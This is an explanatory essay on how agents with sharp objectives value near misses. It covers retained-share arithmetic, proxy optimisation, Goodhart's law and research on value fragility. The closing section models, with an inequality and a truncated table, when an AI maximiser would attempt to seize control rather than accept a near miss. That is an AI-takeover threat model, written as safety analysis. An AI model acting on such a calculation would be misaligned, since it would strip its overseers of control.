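# How Agents with Sharply Specified Objectives Value Approximate Versions of Those Objectives

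## What a near miss is, and how to measure its worth to an agent

In decision theory, an agent is anything that chooses between options according to preferences, such as a person, a company, or a chess program. Its objective is what it prefers to bring about. A sharp objective gives full value to outcomes that meet an exact specification and none to the rest. An agent with a sharp objective for paperclips 30.00 mm long places no value on a clip of any other length, however well it holds paper. A graded objective gives gradually less value to outcomes as they depart from the specification. A near miss is an outcome or an objective that is close to the specified one by some stated measure.

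The value of a near miss to an agent is partly a matter of arithmetic. The question became practical in the study of artificial intelligence, where engineers have to write or train an objective into a machine and will probably get it a little wrong. Whether they can tolerate small errors depends on how much of what they wanted a slightly wrong objective still delivers. The machine will also place some value on the world its designers wanted, and that value affects whether it works with them or against them.

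### Utility and expected utility

A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The LessWrong reference page *utility function* uses the example of an agent for whom the step up from vanilla to chocolate ice cream is 60% as large as the step from no ice cream to vanilla. Assigning 0 to no ice cream, 5 to vanilla and 8 to chocolate expresses those preferences.

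The size of the steps starts to matter when the agent is unsure what it will get. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* describes expected utility theory as an account of how to choose rationally when you are not sure what your acts will lead to. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Vanilla for certain comes to 5. A 50% chance of chocolate, with nothing otherwise, comes to 4, and a 70% chance comes to 5.6. As Johanna Thoma sets out the theory in an introductory entry, it requires an agent to choose an option with the highest expected utility. So the ice cream agent turns down the 50% gamble and accepts the 70% one. An agent that always chooses this way is a maximiser.

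Utility measures how strongly an agent pursues one thing relative to others. It is not a substance the agent tries to collect, and it need not track any physical quantity. The LessWrong page compares a certain $1,000,000 with a 50% chance of $2,000,010. The gamble is worth $5 more on average, yet most people would take the certain million, because the second million would add much less to their lives than the first. If the utilities of nothing, one million and two million are 0, 1 and 1.2, the certain million has a utility of 1 and the gamble 0.6. So a small difference in millimetres or dollars between a near miss and the objective may be a large difference in utility, or none at all.

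In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed when such numbers exist. If an agent can compare any two gambles, and its preferences meet a few other consistency conditions, then it chooses as if it were maximising the expected value of some utility function. An observer can recover that function by offering the agent gambles and watching which it picks. Not everyone accepts the conditions as requirements of rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a separate entry on the rivals of expected utility theory. If an agent follows one of those rivals, its utilities may not be linked to its choices between gambles in this way, and the measure below would lose part of its meaning.

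### An outcome, another agent's objective, a changed objective

The simplest kind of near miss is an outcome close to the one the agent wanted, such as a machine producing a 30.05 mm clip when the agent wanted one of 30.00 mm. The clip's worth is whatever the agent's utility function assigns to it, relative to the alternatives.

A near miss can also be another agent's objective. Suppose a neighbouring factory has its own controller, which pursues clips of 30.05 mm. The first agent has no direct use for that objective, so it has to value it by how the neighbour's results score on the first agent's utility function. Those results may score very differently from the first agent's own, because optimising for two objectives that look alike can produce very different outcomes.

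An engineer may also propose to change the agent's own objective slightly, from 30.00 mm to 30.05 mm. An agent that considers the edit in advance judges it by its current utility function. After the edit it would rate 30.05 mm clips highly, but that future approval doesn't affect its judgment now unless its current objective includes it.

The edit is like the case of the neighbour's factory, except that it leaves nobody pursuing 30.00 mm. Suppose each factory makes 100 clips a day, and the first agent assigns a value of 1 to each clip within 0.01 mm of 30.00 mm. If the neighbour makes 30.05 mm clips, the first agent still gets 100 a day from its own machines. If an engineer instead edits the first agent to pursue 30.05 mm, its machines will produce nothing that it valued before the edit.

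All of these cases need a stated measure of closeness, which people often leave out. *Formalizing the fragility of values*, a research note, gives an extreme example. Putting a minus sign in front of an agent's values changes essentially one bit, yet strong optimisation for the altered version produces the worst possible result. The note adds that small changes usually have small effects. The paperclip edit is a milder example of a small change in the description having a large effect on the result. It changes one digit of the specification and moves the target by 0.05 mm. But if both versions accept only clips within 0.01 mm of the target, one accepts lengths from 29.99 to 30.01 mm and the other from 30.04 to 30.06 mm, so no clip satisfies both.

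### Worthless compared with what?

Saying that a near miss is worth 0 is not enough, because utility has no natural zero. Adding 5 to every number in the ice cream example gives 5, 10 and 13, but the agent still makes the same choices. Doubling every number doesn't change its choices either. The reference entry *Decision Theory* explains that an agent's utility function is unique only once somebody has chosen a unit and a zero. Temperature works the same way, since 0 degrees Celsius and 0 degrees Fahrenheit are different temperatures and neither means an absence of heat.

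So "worthless" has to mean "no better than some baseline", and whoever uses the word should say which baseline. The retained share does this by fixing two points. One is a default outcome, which is what the agent gets if the thing under evaluation doesn't happen, and the other is the best outcome attainable. For an outcome x with utility U(x),

$$\text{retained share of } x = \frac{U(x) - U(\text{default})}{U(\text{best}) - U(\text{default})}$$

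The default has a retained share of 0, the best attainable outcome has a share of 1, and anything worse than the default has a negative share. Adding a constant to every utility, or multiplying every utility by a positive number, leaves the share unchanged because the constant cancels in the subtractions and the multiplier cancels in the division. With no ice cream as the default and chocolate as the best outcome, vanilla has a retained share of 5/8, or 0.625. On the shifted scale, its share is (10 − 5)/(13 − 5), which is also 0.625.

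The number is also the probability at which the agent would be indifferent between having x for certain and a gamble that yields the best outcome with that probability and the default otherwise. The ice cream agent would swap its vanilla for a chance of chocolate above 62.5%, but not for a lower chance.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, use a scale of this form for the future of humanity. They put extinction with no morally valuable successor at 0 and the best feasible future at 1, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future above 0.5 "mostly-great". They define the scale through gambles. The best future is more than twice as good as another if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction is better than a guarantee of the other. They admit that this makes low scores harder to believe than they first sound. Anyone who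 puts a free, happy and abundant world below 0.6 ought to prefer a gamble between the best future and a 40% chance of extinction to a guarantee of that world.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a moral view easygoing if a wide range of futures are close to the best by its standards, and fussy if only a narrow range are. These terms also apply to machine objectives. A sharp objective with a tiny tolerance is about as fussy as possible, while a graded one may be fussy or easygoing depending on how steeply its value falls as outcomes get further from the ideal.

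A low retained share doesn't have to mean a bad outcome. In the *better futures discussion thread with fin moorhouse*, Moorhouse warned against picturing a future worth about a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible one as barren and hollow. Our own world with all the harm and pain removed might score that low, because the best feasible future might be so much better. The share depends on the best feasible outcome as well as the actual one. Suppose that an agent values each extra clip equally and has 1,000 of them. If 1,000 is the most it could have had, its share is 1. If somebody then discovers enough steel for a million, the share drops to 0.001, even though the agent still has all its clips.

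### One paperclip under three rules

Suppose an agent wants one paperclip 30.00 mm long and gets one of 30.05 mm. The default is no clip, with a utility of 0, and an exact clip is attainable, with a utility of 1. With these hypothetical figures, the clip's utility equals its retained share. Under an all-or-nothing rule with a tolerance of 0.01 mm, the clip is worth 0. With a tolerance of 0.1 mm, it is worth 1. If value falls linearly from 1 at the exact length to 0 at a distance of 1 mm, the clip is worth 0.95.

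| Rule | 30.005 mm | 30.05 mm | 30.5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|
| All or nothing, ±0.01 mm | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Band, ±0.1 mm | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Even fall to zero over 1 mm | 0.995 | 0.95 | 0.5 |

The band looks like the generous rule if you only check the 30.05 mm clip. At 30.5 mm it gives nothing, and the graded rule still gives half. A band is really a sharp objective with a looser specification, and it has the same cliff a little further out. (How bands change what an agent does is a separate matter from how they score a single clip.)

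These numbers determine which gambles each agent would accept. Suppose each agent can trade the 30.05 mm clip for a chance of getting an exact one, and gets no clip if it loses. The all-or-nothing agent accepts at any chance above zero. The graded agent accepts only if the chance is above 95%. The band agent never gains from the trade, because the 30.05 mm clip is already worth as much to it as an exact one.

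An agent with a sharp objective places no value on a clip it knows is a near miss, but it does value a clip that might be close enough to count. If the agent can't measure the clip and thinks there is an 80% chance that its length is within 0.01 mm of the target, then having the clip is worth 0.8.

The choice of default can change the retained share a great deal. Under the same graded rule, the 30.05 mm clip is worth 0.95. If the agent would otherwise have had a 30.20 mm clip, worth 0.80, the retained share is (0.95 − 0.80)/(1 − 0.80), or 0.75. If it would otherwise have had a 30.02 mm clip, worth 0.98, the share is −1.5, and the agent would prefer to avoid the near miss.

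The share also depends on the best attainable outcome. Suppose no available machine can get closer to the target than 30.03 mm. The graded agent's best attainable utility is then 0.97, and the 30.05 mm clip has a share of about 0.98. For the all-or-nothing agent, the best attainable outcome and the default both score 0, so the share is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. This result is awkward but seems to me right in substance, because an agent whose specification nobody can meet has no reason to prefer any available clip to any other, or to none.

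### Where the question comes from

The best-known claim about near misses concerns human values. Yudkowsky (2009), in *Value is Fragile*, argued that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morals reliably and in detail. His main example is boredom. A mind that had nearly all human values but lacked our dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it until the end of time. Measured by how many human values it has, this mind is a very near miss, but Yudkowsky expects people to find its future close to worthless.

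Yudkowsky gives two more cases. One mind seeks the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they refer to anything, so it feels that it has made discoveries and helped friends without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience of them, though he isn't sure this is possible. Retellings tend to omit his qualification that "Not every single blow will shatter all value". His claim requires only that there be more than one component whose loss would be enough to do so. He names no baseline, but he says nobody would mourn the loss of the resulting future, which suggests that his zero point is having no future at all.

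Yudkowsky argues that a capable mind wouldn't necessarily develop boredom just because exploring is useful. He expects most maximisers to explore only as far as it was useful, then spend most of their time on the best option found so far. He attributes wanting novelty for its own sake to the peculiar way humans evolved.

*Value is Complex and Fragile* restates the point for a popular audience, as a warning to anyone who writes specifications. Its example is a device that makes a stated outcome more probable, used by someone whose mother is trapped in a burning building. Told to get her out, the device blows up the building and throws her body clear. When the user rules out explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck. A much more careful wording gets her out unharmed, but twelve of the thirteen firemen who went in are killed or crippled. Each version is closer than the last to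 what the user meant, if closeness means the number of conditions it gets right.

In the comments under Yudkowsky's essay, one reader objected that the claim isn't properly defined until somebody specifies how to sample the possible utility functions, which is again the problem of measuring closeness. Another doubted that humans agree with each other enough for "human value" to be a single target, and expected that even a future built on human morals might horrify him. A third, Jordan, imagined paperclip maximisers that had arisen in different galaxies "with slightly different notions of what a paperclip is", and thought the result might be quite interesting. Jordan was judging the scene as a human spectator, whereas one of the maximisers would judge it by how many of its neighbours' paperclips fit its own notion of a paperclip.

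Carlsmith (2024), in *Value fragility and AI takeover*, made the claim general enough to cover that case. He defines value fragility as the claim that slightly different values, when optimised very hard, each lead to outcomes that the other side finds nearly worthless. His first definition concerns agents' "values on reflection", the consistent set of values that an agent would endorse after some idealised process of thinking them through. He then offers a version that drops reflection and compares any two value systems, human or not, that differ at least slightly.

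If A's values differ slightly from B's, the reverse is also true, so the claim that value is fragile applies in both directions. Yudkowsky asked how humans would judge a future run by an almost-right AI. Carlsmith adds that the AI may think just as little of a future run by humans, which affects whether it has a reason to seize control. He doesn't claim to have shown that value fragility is true. He considers many of the terms too imprecise for a clean test and asks for more rigorous work on when to expect it.

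The general claim is symmetric, but particular pairs of agents can break the symmetry. Carlsmith mentions "make at least one paperclip" and "maximize paperclips" as value systems to which fragility doesn't apply, but this is right in only one direction. Suppose there is steel for 1,000 clips and none are made by default. If the maximiser is in control, it makes 1,000, and the agent that wanted at least one has a retained share of 1. If that agent is in control instead and stops after making one clip, the maximiser's retained share is 0.001.

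## How much survives when someone optimises for a slightly different objective

How much a slightly different objective delivers depends on how the difference is measured. People may call two objectives close if they give every outcome nearly the same score, agree exactly on most outcomes but differ greatly on a few, have written descriptions that differ by a single digit, or reward the same things but trade them off at different rates. Only the first kind of closeness guarantees that maximising one objective gives a nearly ideal result by the other.

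### Nearly equal scores on every outcome

Let U be the utility function that an agent cares about, and let V be another utility function on the same scale. Suppose that V differs from U by at most ε on every available option x, so that |V(x) − U(x)| ≤ ε. Call the best option by U's standard u\*, and the best by V's standard v\*. Somebody maximises V and so picks v\*. The loss to U has a limit, which takes three lines to find:

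1. U(v\*) ≥ V(v\*) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at v\*.
2. V(v\*) ≥ V(u\*), because no option has a higher V than v\*.
3. V(u\*) ≥ U(u\*) − ε, because the functions differ by at most ε at u\*.

Chaining the lines together gives

$$U(v^*) \ge U(u^*) - 2\varepsilon$$

The loss can be as large as 2ε, because V may be too high for the chosen option and too low for the rejected one. Suppose U assigns two options utilities of 1 and 0.96, while V assigns both 0.98. Then ε is 0.02, and a V-maximiser that breaks the tie the wrong way loses 0.04. If the default has a utility of 0 and the best outcome has a utility of 1, the retained share is 0.96. The argument also covers gambles, since two functions that differ by at most ε on every outcome have expected values that differ by at most ε on every gamble.

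Whether 2ε is small depends on how much better the best option is than the default. If the difference is only 0.03, a loss of 0.04 leaves the agent worse off than the default, with a retained share of about −0.33. ε also depends on the scale of V. Multiplying V by ten changes none of the V-maximiser's choices but moves V far from U, so anyone measuring ε should first rescale V to fit U as closely as possible.

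Stuart Armstrong's *On the fragility of values* gives a version of this result in which a term W, always between 0 and 1, is added to a utility function U that captures what people want. Let u\* be the best option according to U. An AI that maximises U + W picks an option x for which U(x) + W(x) is at least U(u\*) + W(u\*). W can't differ by more than 1 between the two options, so U(x) is at most 1 below U(u\*). This is the 2ε bound with ε = 1/2, because subtracting 1/2 from W changes no choices and keeps the sum within 1/2 of U everywhere. Armstrong concludes that the AI's world will be good, provided that one unit is a small amount on U's scale.

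Armstrong's contrasting example is a utility function, U, with a hundred components, such as friendship, love and autonomy. U equals the lowest of the hundred, so a good world can't neglect any of them. A programmer forgets autonomy and writes V, the lowest of the other ninety-nine. A V-maximiser has no reason to raise autonomy above zero, so U will probably be zero in the world it makes. If it raises the other components to 10 each, V is 10 and U is 0, so the functions differ by 10 at the option the V-maximiser chooses. Armstrong takes this to show that values are fragile while somebody is writing them down, but fairly robust once they are in a utility function.

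Several readers disagreed with Armstrong. One pointed out that the modern world makes a great deal of carbon dioxide without trying to maximise it, and that autonomy might likewise appear because it helps with the other components. Armstrong replied that most things nobody maximises don't appear as by-products, and that only a few of all the possible molecules are in mass production. Another reader thought V looked quite close to U compared with the utility function of a paperclip maximiser. V is close in the number of components it shares with U, but sharing ninety-nine out of a hundred gives no protection when U depends entirely on whichever component is lowest.

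Some objectives tolerate a small change in their description. *Formalizing the fragility of values* gives the example of a convex loss function, which is roughly bowl-shaped. A small change to its parameters moves the bottom of the bowl only slightly. The graded paperclip rule, whose score falls evenly to zero over 1 mm, is similar. Moving the target from 30.00 to 30.05 mm changes no clip's score by more than 0.05, so the bound on the loss is 0.10. The actual loss is 0.05, because the original rule gives a 30.05 mm clip a score of 0.95.

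### Sharp objectives that read alike

If each objective accepts only clips within 0.01 mm of its target, none of the value survives the same one-digit change. The accepted ranges don't overlap, so the 30.05 mm agent's best world contains nothing that the 30.00 mm agent values. At 30.00 mm one objective gives 1 and the other gives 0, so ε is 1. The bound then allows a loss of 2, which rules nothing out because the scale only runs from 0 to 1.

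Widening the bands can help, but how much depends on more than the two objectives. With a tolerance of 0.1 mm, one agent accepts lengths from 29.90 to 30.10 mm and the other from 29.95 to 30.15 mm, so the bands overlap by three quarters. The 30.05 mm agent is indifferent between all the lengths in its band, so something other than length will decide which it makes. If it picks lengths evenly at random, 75% of its clips count for the other agent. If it wants as many clips as possible and is short of wire, it will make them all 29.95 mm long, and they all count. If it has plenty of wire and its machine runs faster at longer settings, it will make them all 30.15 mm long, and none of them count.

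### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the rule that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target. *Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) traces it to a 1975 paper by Charles Goodhart on UK monetary policy. Neth's example is a university department that measures its research success by counting publications. At first, trying to publish more makes the research better. Later the staff publish many variations of the same paper, and the count keeps rising while the research gets worse.

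A commenter under Carlsmith's essay on value fragility used the 2ε bound to argue that Goodhart problems are about generalisation rather than approximation. If a proxy is close to the true utility function everywhere, maximising it is safe. So when maximising a proxy goes badly wrong, there must be some region where the proxy isn't even roughly right. The publication count was a decent guide to research success for the papers the department wrote before anybody rewarded the count, but a bad guide for the papers it wrote afterwards.

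This seems right to me, and it means an engineer needs to check a proxy's error at the option a machine will choose when maximising it. That option may be unlike anything people have looked at before, so the proxy's average error on familiar cases is a poor guide to what will happen.

### Agreement on most outcomes

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* which value functions can pass a test that doesn't check everything. In their model, researchers train an agent until its value function g passes some test of similarity to the human value function f, then deploy the agent to optimise the world.

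Cross and colleagues define an optimiser as a rule that takes a target function g, a starting probability for each state of the world, and an amount of optimising power k. It returns new probabilities, which are the same as the starting ones when k is zero. As k rises, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, nearly all the probability moves to states where g is close to its highest value. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's starting probability by e^{kg(x)} and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

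An objective g is called η-catastrophic for the human value function f if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected value of f ends up no higher than η as the optimiser's power grows without limit. If η is the lowest value f can take, g is called catastrophic. The definition is demanding because it excludes a function that ruins the world under some optimisers and improves it under others.

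Their simplest model has a finite number of states with values from 0 to 1. The test requires that g and f differ on at most a fraction β of the states. If humans regard no state as perfect and don't value all states equally, a catastrophic g can pass whenever β allows even one disagreement. The proof constructs such a g from f by changing the worst state's score to 1 and keeping all other scores the same.

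Cross and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that controls two railway switches as two trains approach a junction. Humans want both trains to go straight. If both turn, they crash. In the table below, the agent agrees with the humans about three of the four settings. The last column applies the Boltzmann rule at k = 10, with the four settings equally likely at first.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value | Probability at k = 10 |
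|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.26 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.04 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.002 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.70 |

Expected human value starts at 0.50 and falls to about 0.26 at k = 10 and about 0.04 at k = 30. A test that allows errors on a quarter of the settings would pass this agent, and the problem gets worse with more switches. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings, and the test would have to allow no errors to exclude every catastrophic function.

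The outlook is a little better if humans regard some states as perfect. A catastrophic g must then lower the value of every perfect state as well as raise the value of a bad one. If m of the N states are perfect, that takes at least m + 1 disagreements, so a test with β below (m + 1)/N will exclude g. Cross and colleagues prove this for functions that take at least three different values, but the same count works for a sharp objective that gives only 0 or 1.

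The paperclip agents fit this model if lengths come in steps of 0.01 mm, which gives 2,001 possible lengths from 20.00 to 40.00 mm. With a tolerance of 0.01 mm, the 30.00 mm agent counts three of them as perfect, so a proxy can be catastrophic if it disagrees on just four lengths, or 0.2% of the total. The 30.05 mm objective disagrees on six and is catastrophic, with a retained share of zero even though the two objectives agree on 99.7% of lengths.

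With a tolerance of 0.1 mm, there are 21 perfect lengths, and a proxy must disagree with the original objective on at least 22 lengths to be catastrophic. The 30.05 mm objective disagrees on only ten, so it can't be catastrophic in this sense. It can still produce nothing but useless clips, as the case of the fast machine shows, because passing the test means only that some optimisers would choose a length that both objectives count as perfect.

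Cross and colleagues then allow the states to vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. Both functions are continuous and range from 0 to 1. A function passes the test if the probability that it disagrees with the human value function by more than α on a randomly drawn state is below β. They prove that for any human value function, however small α and β are, some catastrophic function passes.

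The construction starts with a copy of f and trims its highest and lowest values by too little for the test to detect. It then adds a thin spike that reaches 1 at the state humans consider worst, and a second spike that drops to 0 somewhere else, so that the function covers the full range. Narrowing the spikes makes the test less likely to sample one. If the world has a single dimension running from 0 to 1, the test samples it uniformly, and β is 0.001, then the function will pass if each spike extends less than 0.00025 to either side of its centre. A powerful enough optimiser will still end up at the top of the upward spike, where human value is 0.

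This is consistent with the 2ε bound because the functions aren't close everywhere. At the top of the spike, g is 1 and f is 0. If the largest gap were at most 0.02, the loss couldn't exceed 0.04. But the largest gap is hard to know because it depends on every state, and a tester who samples states will almost never hit a spike that is thin enough. An optimiser may also need a great deal of power to find the spike. Under the Boltzmann rule, the spike has to outweigh a much larger region that scores nearly as well, so a thinner spike takes more power to find.

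### The same attributes, traded at different rates

Suppose training makes the agent care about everything humans care about, and the only mistake is in how much each thing matters to it. In their last model, Cross and colleagues describe the world by a list of attributes. Humans and the agent both always prefer more of each attribute, other things equal, but the agent may trade them off differently. Cross and colleagues call the agent's value function a tradeoff proxy.

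Such an agent moves towards the Pareto frontier, the set of feasible points where increasing any attribute requires reducing another. If the feasible region is bounded, an η-catastrophic tradeoff proxy exists exactly when some point on the frontier has a human value of η or less. So the outcome can be no worse for humans than the worst point on the frontier.

Their example is a restaurant whose agent cares about the number of meals served and customer satisfaction. With a fixed budget, better ingredients mean fewer meals. Humans presumably want a compromise. But a function can increase with both attributes and still have its highest feasible value where the agent serves as many meals as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

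The shape of the frontier affects how much a wrong exchange rate costs. Suppose humans value 2a + b and the agent maximises a + 2b, and take the point with none of either as the default. If the feasible points satisfy a + b ≤ 10, the agent goes to a = 0, b = 10. Humans get 10 when they could have had 20, a retained share of 0.5. If the frontier is instead a quarter circle, a² + b² = 100, the agent stops at about a = 4.5, b = 8.9, and the share is 0.8. The worst point on the quarter circle is worth 10 to humans, out of a possible 22.4, so no tradeoff proxy can push the share below about 0.45. (I chose these figures for illustration.)

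The agent can drive human value to its minimum only if the region has an odd shape, such as a tilted rhombus with the humans' best point at one corner and their worst at the opposite corner, both on the frontier. Cross and colleagues say such shapes are possible but not very natural, and they say the same of regions where no tradeoff proxy does any harm.

### Attributes left out

Leaving an attribute out of an objective is usually a worse mistake than getting its weight wrong. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a human who cares about L attributes and a robot whose objective includes only J of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, and each attribute has a lowest possible level. They prove that if the robot's optimisation settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest level. If one were any higher,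 the robot could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase one that is in its objective.

Their example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and they value the sum of the four. The squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure than well-being, so the designers put only those two in the objective.

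As a made-up example, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. The system moves resources from the second pair to the first, keeping the two attributes in each pair equal. The total reaches its maximum of 20 when all four attributes are at 5, but the system continues. When revenue and engagement reach 7 each, the total is back to 16. The system then drives diversity and well-being to zero to raise revenue and engagement to about 7.07 each, which improves its own score by 1% and cuts the total to 14.1. With the starting point as the default, the retained share is −0.46.

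Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss has no limit under a condition they call compactness. Roughly, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to states that are either impossible or undesirable. If the condition holds, then for any level of utility, optimising an incomplete objective eventually lowers the human's utility to that level or below, provided that some attribute the objective omits can fall far enough.

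Neth accepts the result about unmentioned attributes but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for explaining when proxies fail. He gives an example with two non-negative features, happiness x and beauty y. Feasible states satisfy 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at 0.

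Compactness holds here, but whether the agent has done harm depends on the starting point. True utility falls from 6 to 4.25 if the agent starts at (3, 3), but rises from 4 to 4.25 if it starts at (2, 2). With those starting points as defaults, the retained shares are about −2.7 and 0.09. If the default is to have neither happiness nor beauty, the share is 0.64. So compactness does not guarantee that optimising the proxy makes things worse. It is also stricter than necessary, because it rules out every utility function with a lower limit, and proxies can fail even when utility has one.

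Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance requires every truly best state to keep at least one unmentioned feature above its lowest level, so maximising the proxy doesn't lead to a best state. Actual Balance is stronger, requiring that some unmentioned feature is above its lowest level now and that any feasible state with that feature at its lowest would be worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then eventually makes things worse than they are today, so the retained share is negative when the status quo is the default. Actual Balance needs only a ranking of states, so it doesn't depend on utilities having meaningful sizes.

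I think Actual Balance is the most useful of these conditions in practice, because an engineer can check one attribute at a time by asking whether we would be worse off than today if it went to its minimum, whatever we got in return. If we would, and the objective doesn't mention the attribute, the objective is unsafe to maximise without limit. However, the result concerns the long run, and Neth doesn't say how soon the harm arrives.

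Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest two solutions. If the robot can hold all the unmentioned attributes at their starting levels, then every gain on its own objective is also a gain in true utility. Alternatively, a human can keep updating the objective as conditions change, which gives steady improvement if the robot wastes nothing and doesn't move too fast for the human to react. Neth objects that people leave attributes out largely because they can't measure them, and both methods seem to require measuring them. He prefers stopping the robot when true utility starts to fall. This requires a robot that lets people switch it off, and people need to know only whether true utility is rising or falling, though even that can be hard to tell.

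### How likely a bad proxy is

Cross and colleagues prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce one. They admit that the function with the spikes isn't particularly natural, and they expect the most natural functions that pass a strict test to be well aligned with humanity. Estimating the odds would require assigning a probability to each function that training could produce. Assuming that simpler functions are more likely doesn't settle those probabilities, because simplicity depends on the language used to describe the functions, and changing the language can make any given function's probability as large or as small as you like. Cross and colleagues recommend designs that limit optimisation, such as quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted distribution of actions.

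In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study fixed objectives that score outcomes rather than actions. They measure how close an objective is to what the designer really wants by the number of bits of information it carries about it. They argue that, under certain conditions, virtually any such objective leads a capable enough agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information.

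They define catastrophe using two baselines. The first is the value of acting with no knowledge of the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for instance, just falls over, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of skilfully optimising an objective unrelated to the designer's wishes, which they expect to be much worse. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two. The danger therefore comes from competence, and they show that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable.

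Much depends on whether their conditions hold in the real world. They consider situations where the vast majority of outcomes are worth about zero to the designer and a few are very good or terrible. That is close to assuming that the designer's own objective is sharp. If a wide range of outcomes were nearly as good as the best, I would expect a rough objective to do much better.

Bits of information are also an imperfect measure of closeness. The negative of the designer's utility function carries exactly as much information about the designer's wishes as the original, so by this measure it is a perfect match.

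### Near misses that are worse than nothing

In an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, Brian Tomasik describes a scenario he calls SignFlip, in which an AI contains a perfect representation of humanity's utility function until a cosmic ray or a programmer's mistake reverses the sign. The AI then seeks the worst outcome it can reach. The more precisely people have specified their values, the worse the result, because the AI has a more exact description of what to avoid giving them.

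Tomasik regards SignFlip as a toy example and hopes it is unrealistic. Error-correcting memory would fix errors caused by cosmic rays, and separate teams could specify the utility function independently to catch human mistakes. A similarity test would also easily catch a flipped sign, since the reversed function disagrees with the original almost everywhere, but only if the error was already present when the test was run.

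He gives a real example from the 2016 US presidential campaign, when John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's campaign, received a fake Google security warning. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff whether it was real, and Charles Delavan replied that it was "a legitimate email". Delavan later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Either a correct reply or gibberish would have protected the account, but this almost correct reply gave the hackers access.

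In Tomasik's other scenario, MisconfiguredMinds, people ask an AI to fill the universe with happy creatures. The AI's definition of a happy mind is slightly wrong, so it creates vast numbers of abnormal minds that suffer from depression, anxiety or worse. He expects each mind to suffer far less than under SignFlip, because the suffering is a side effect and not the goal. But an AI designed only to make paperclips wouldn't have set out to create the minds at all.

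The harm from reversing an objective depends on how much worse than the default the outcome can get. Most futures contain very few paperclips compared with the number that could be made, so an agent that wants paperclips loses almost nothing relative to the default if its successor minimises them. Someone who wants to minimise suffering can lose far more. Tomasik supposes that the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible. If that amount is one unit, removing it all would gain one unit, while SignFlip would add 999,999 units of suffering, which is a retained share of −999,999. On these figures, giving the AI a concern for suffering does more harm than good on average if the chance of SignFlip is more than about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and doesn't claim that its conclusion is right all things considered.

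He also suggests that the risk of near misses first rises and then falls as people do more work on alignment. The AI's goals would be unrelated to human values if nobody did this work and would match them if the work were perfect, so near misses happen only in between. Nobody knows whether we have passed the point where this risk is highest.

This curve leaves out every other source of suffering, and Tomasik isn't sure that near misses are worse overall. An AI with roughly human values might at least refuse to create creatures in extreme agony, whereas a paperclip maximiser might simulate them if that helped it make more paperclips.

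## When an agent acts against a near miss

An agent that finds a near miss worthless gains nothing by destroying it. In the two-factory case, one controller wants clips of 30.00 mm and its neighbour makes clips of 30.05 mm. The first controller is indifferent to the neighbour's clips and has no reason to melt them down, because doing so wouldn't give it any more 30.00 mm clips.

That changes if the near miss uses something the agent wants. When steel runs short, each 30.05 mm clip contains steel that could have gone into a 30.00 mm one, so the first controller has a reason to take it. The controller also has a reason to act if the neighbour threatens its plans, for example by intending to take the first factory's steel. It would have the same reasons to act against a factory that made staples, because being close to the target has no value under a sharp objective.

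In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith makes a similar point about utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about as much well-being as possible. (Clippy is a nickname for a paperclip maximiser.) A utilitarian with enough power would, at least in theory, replace human bodies with whatever arrangement of matter produces pleasure most efficiently. It wouldn't have to dislike anybody to do this, because its reason would be that the same atoms could produce more pleasure in another arrangement.

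People can also lose out without any AI scheming against them or trying to seize power. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes how companies, states and individuals hand influence to AI systems because the systems are useful and because competition adds pressure to do so. The rest of this section covers the narrower case in which an agent chooses to act.

### The condition for acting

Suppose an agent can either accept a near miss or try to take control and get what it wants most. Let 0 be the outcome in which people shut the agent down and nobody pursues its objective, and let 1 be full control. Accepting gives the agent a retained share of r. An attempt succeeds with probability p, and if it fails the agent is left with f. The attempt also costs c, which covers the resources it uses and anything the agent dislikes doing along the way. A maximiser makes the attempt when

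$$p + (1-p)f - c > r$$

Collecting the terms in p and dividing by 1 − f, which is positive if failure is worse than success, gives

$$p > \frac{r + c - f}{1 - f}$$

The top of the fraction is what the agent loses if it fails, r − f, plus what it loses by trying at all, c. The bottom is the difference in value between success and failure. The table gives the lowest chance of success at which the agent would act when c = 0.01. All the figures are invented.

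| Retained share if it accepts | Failure leaves it no worse off (f = r) | Failure leaves it with 0 | Failure leaves it with −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.505 |
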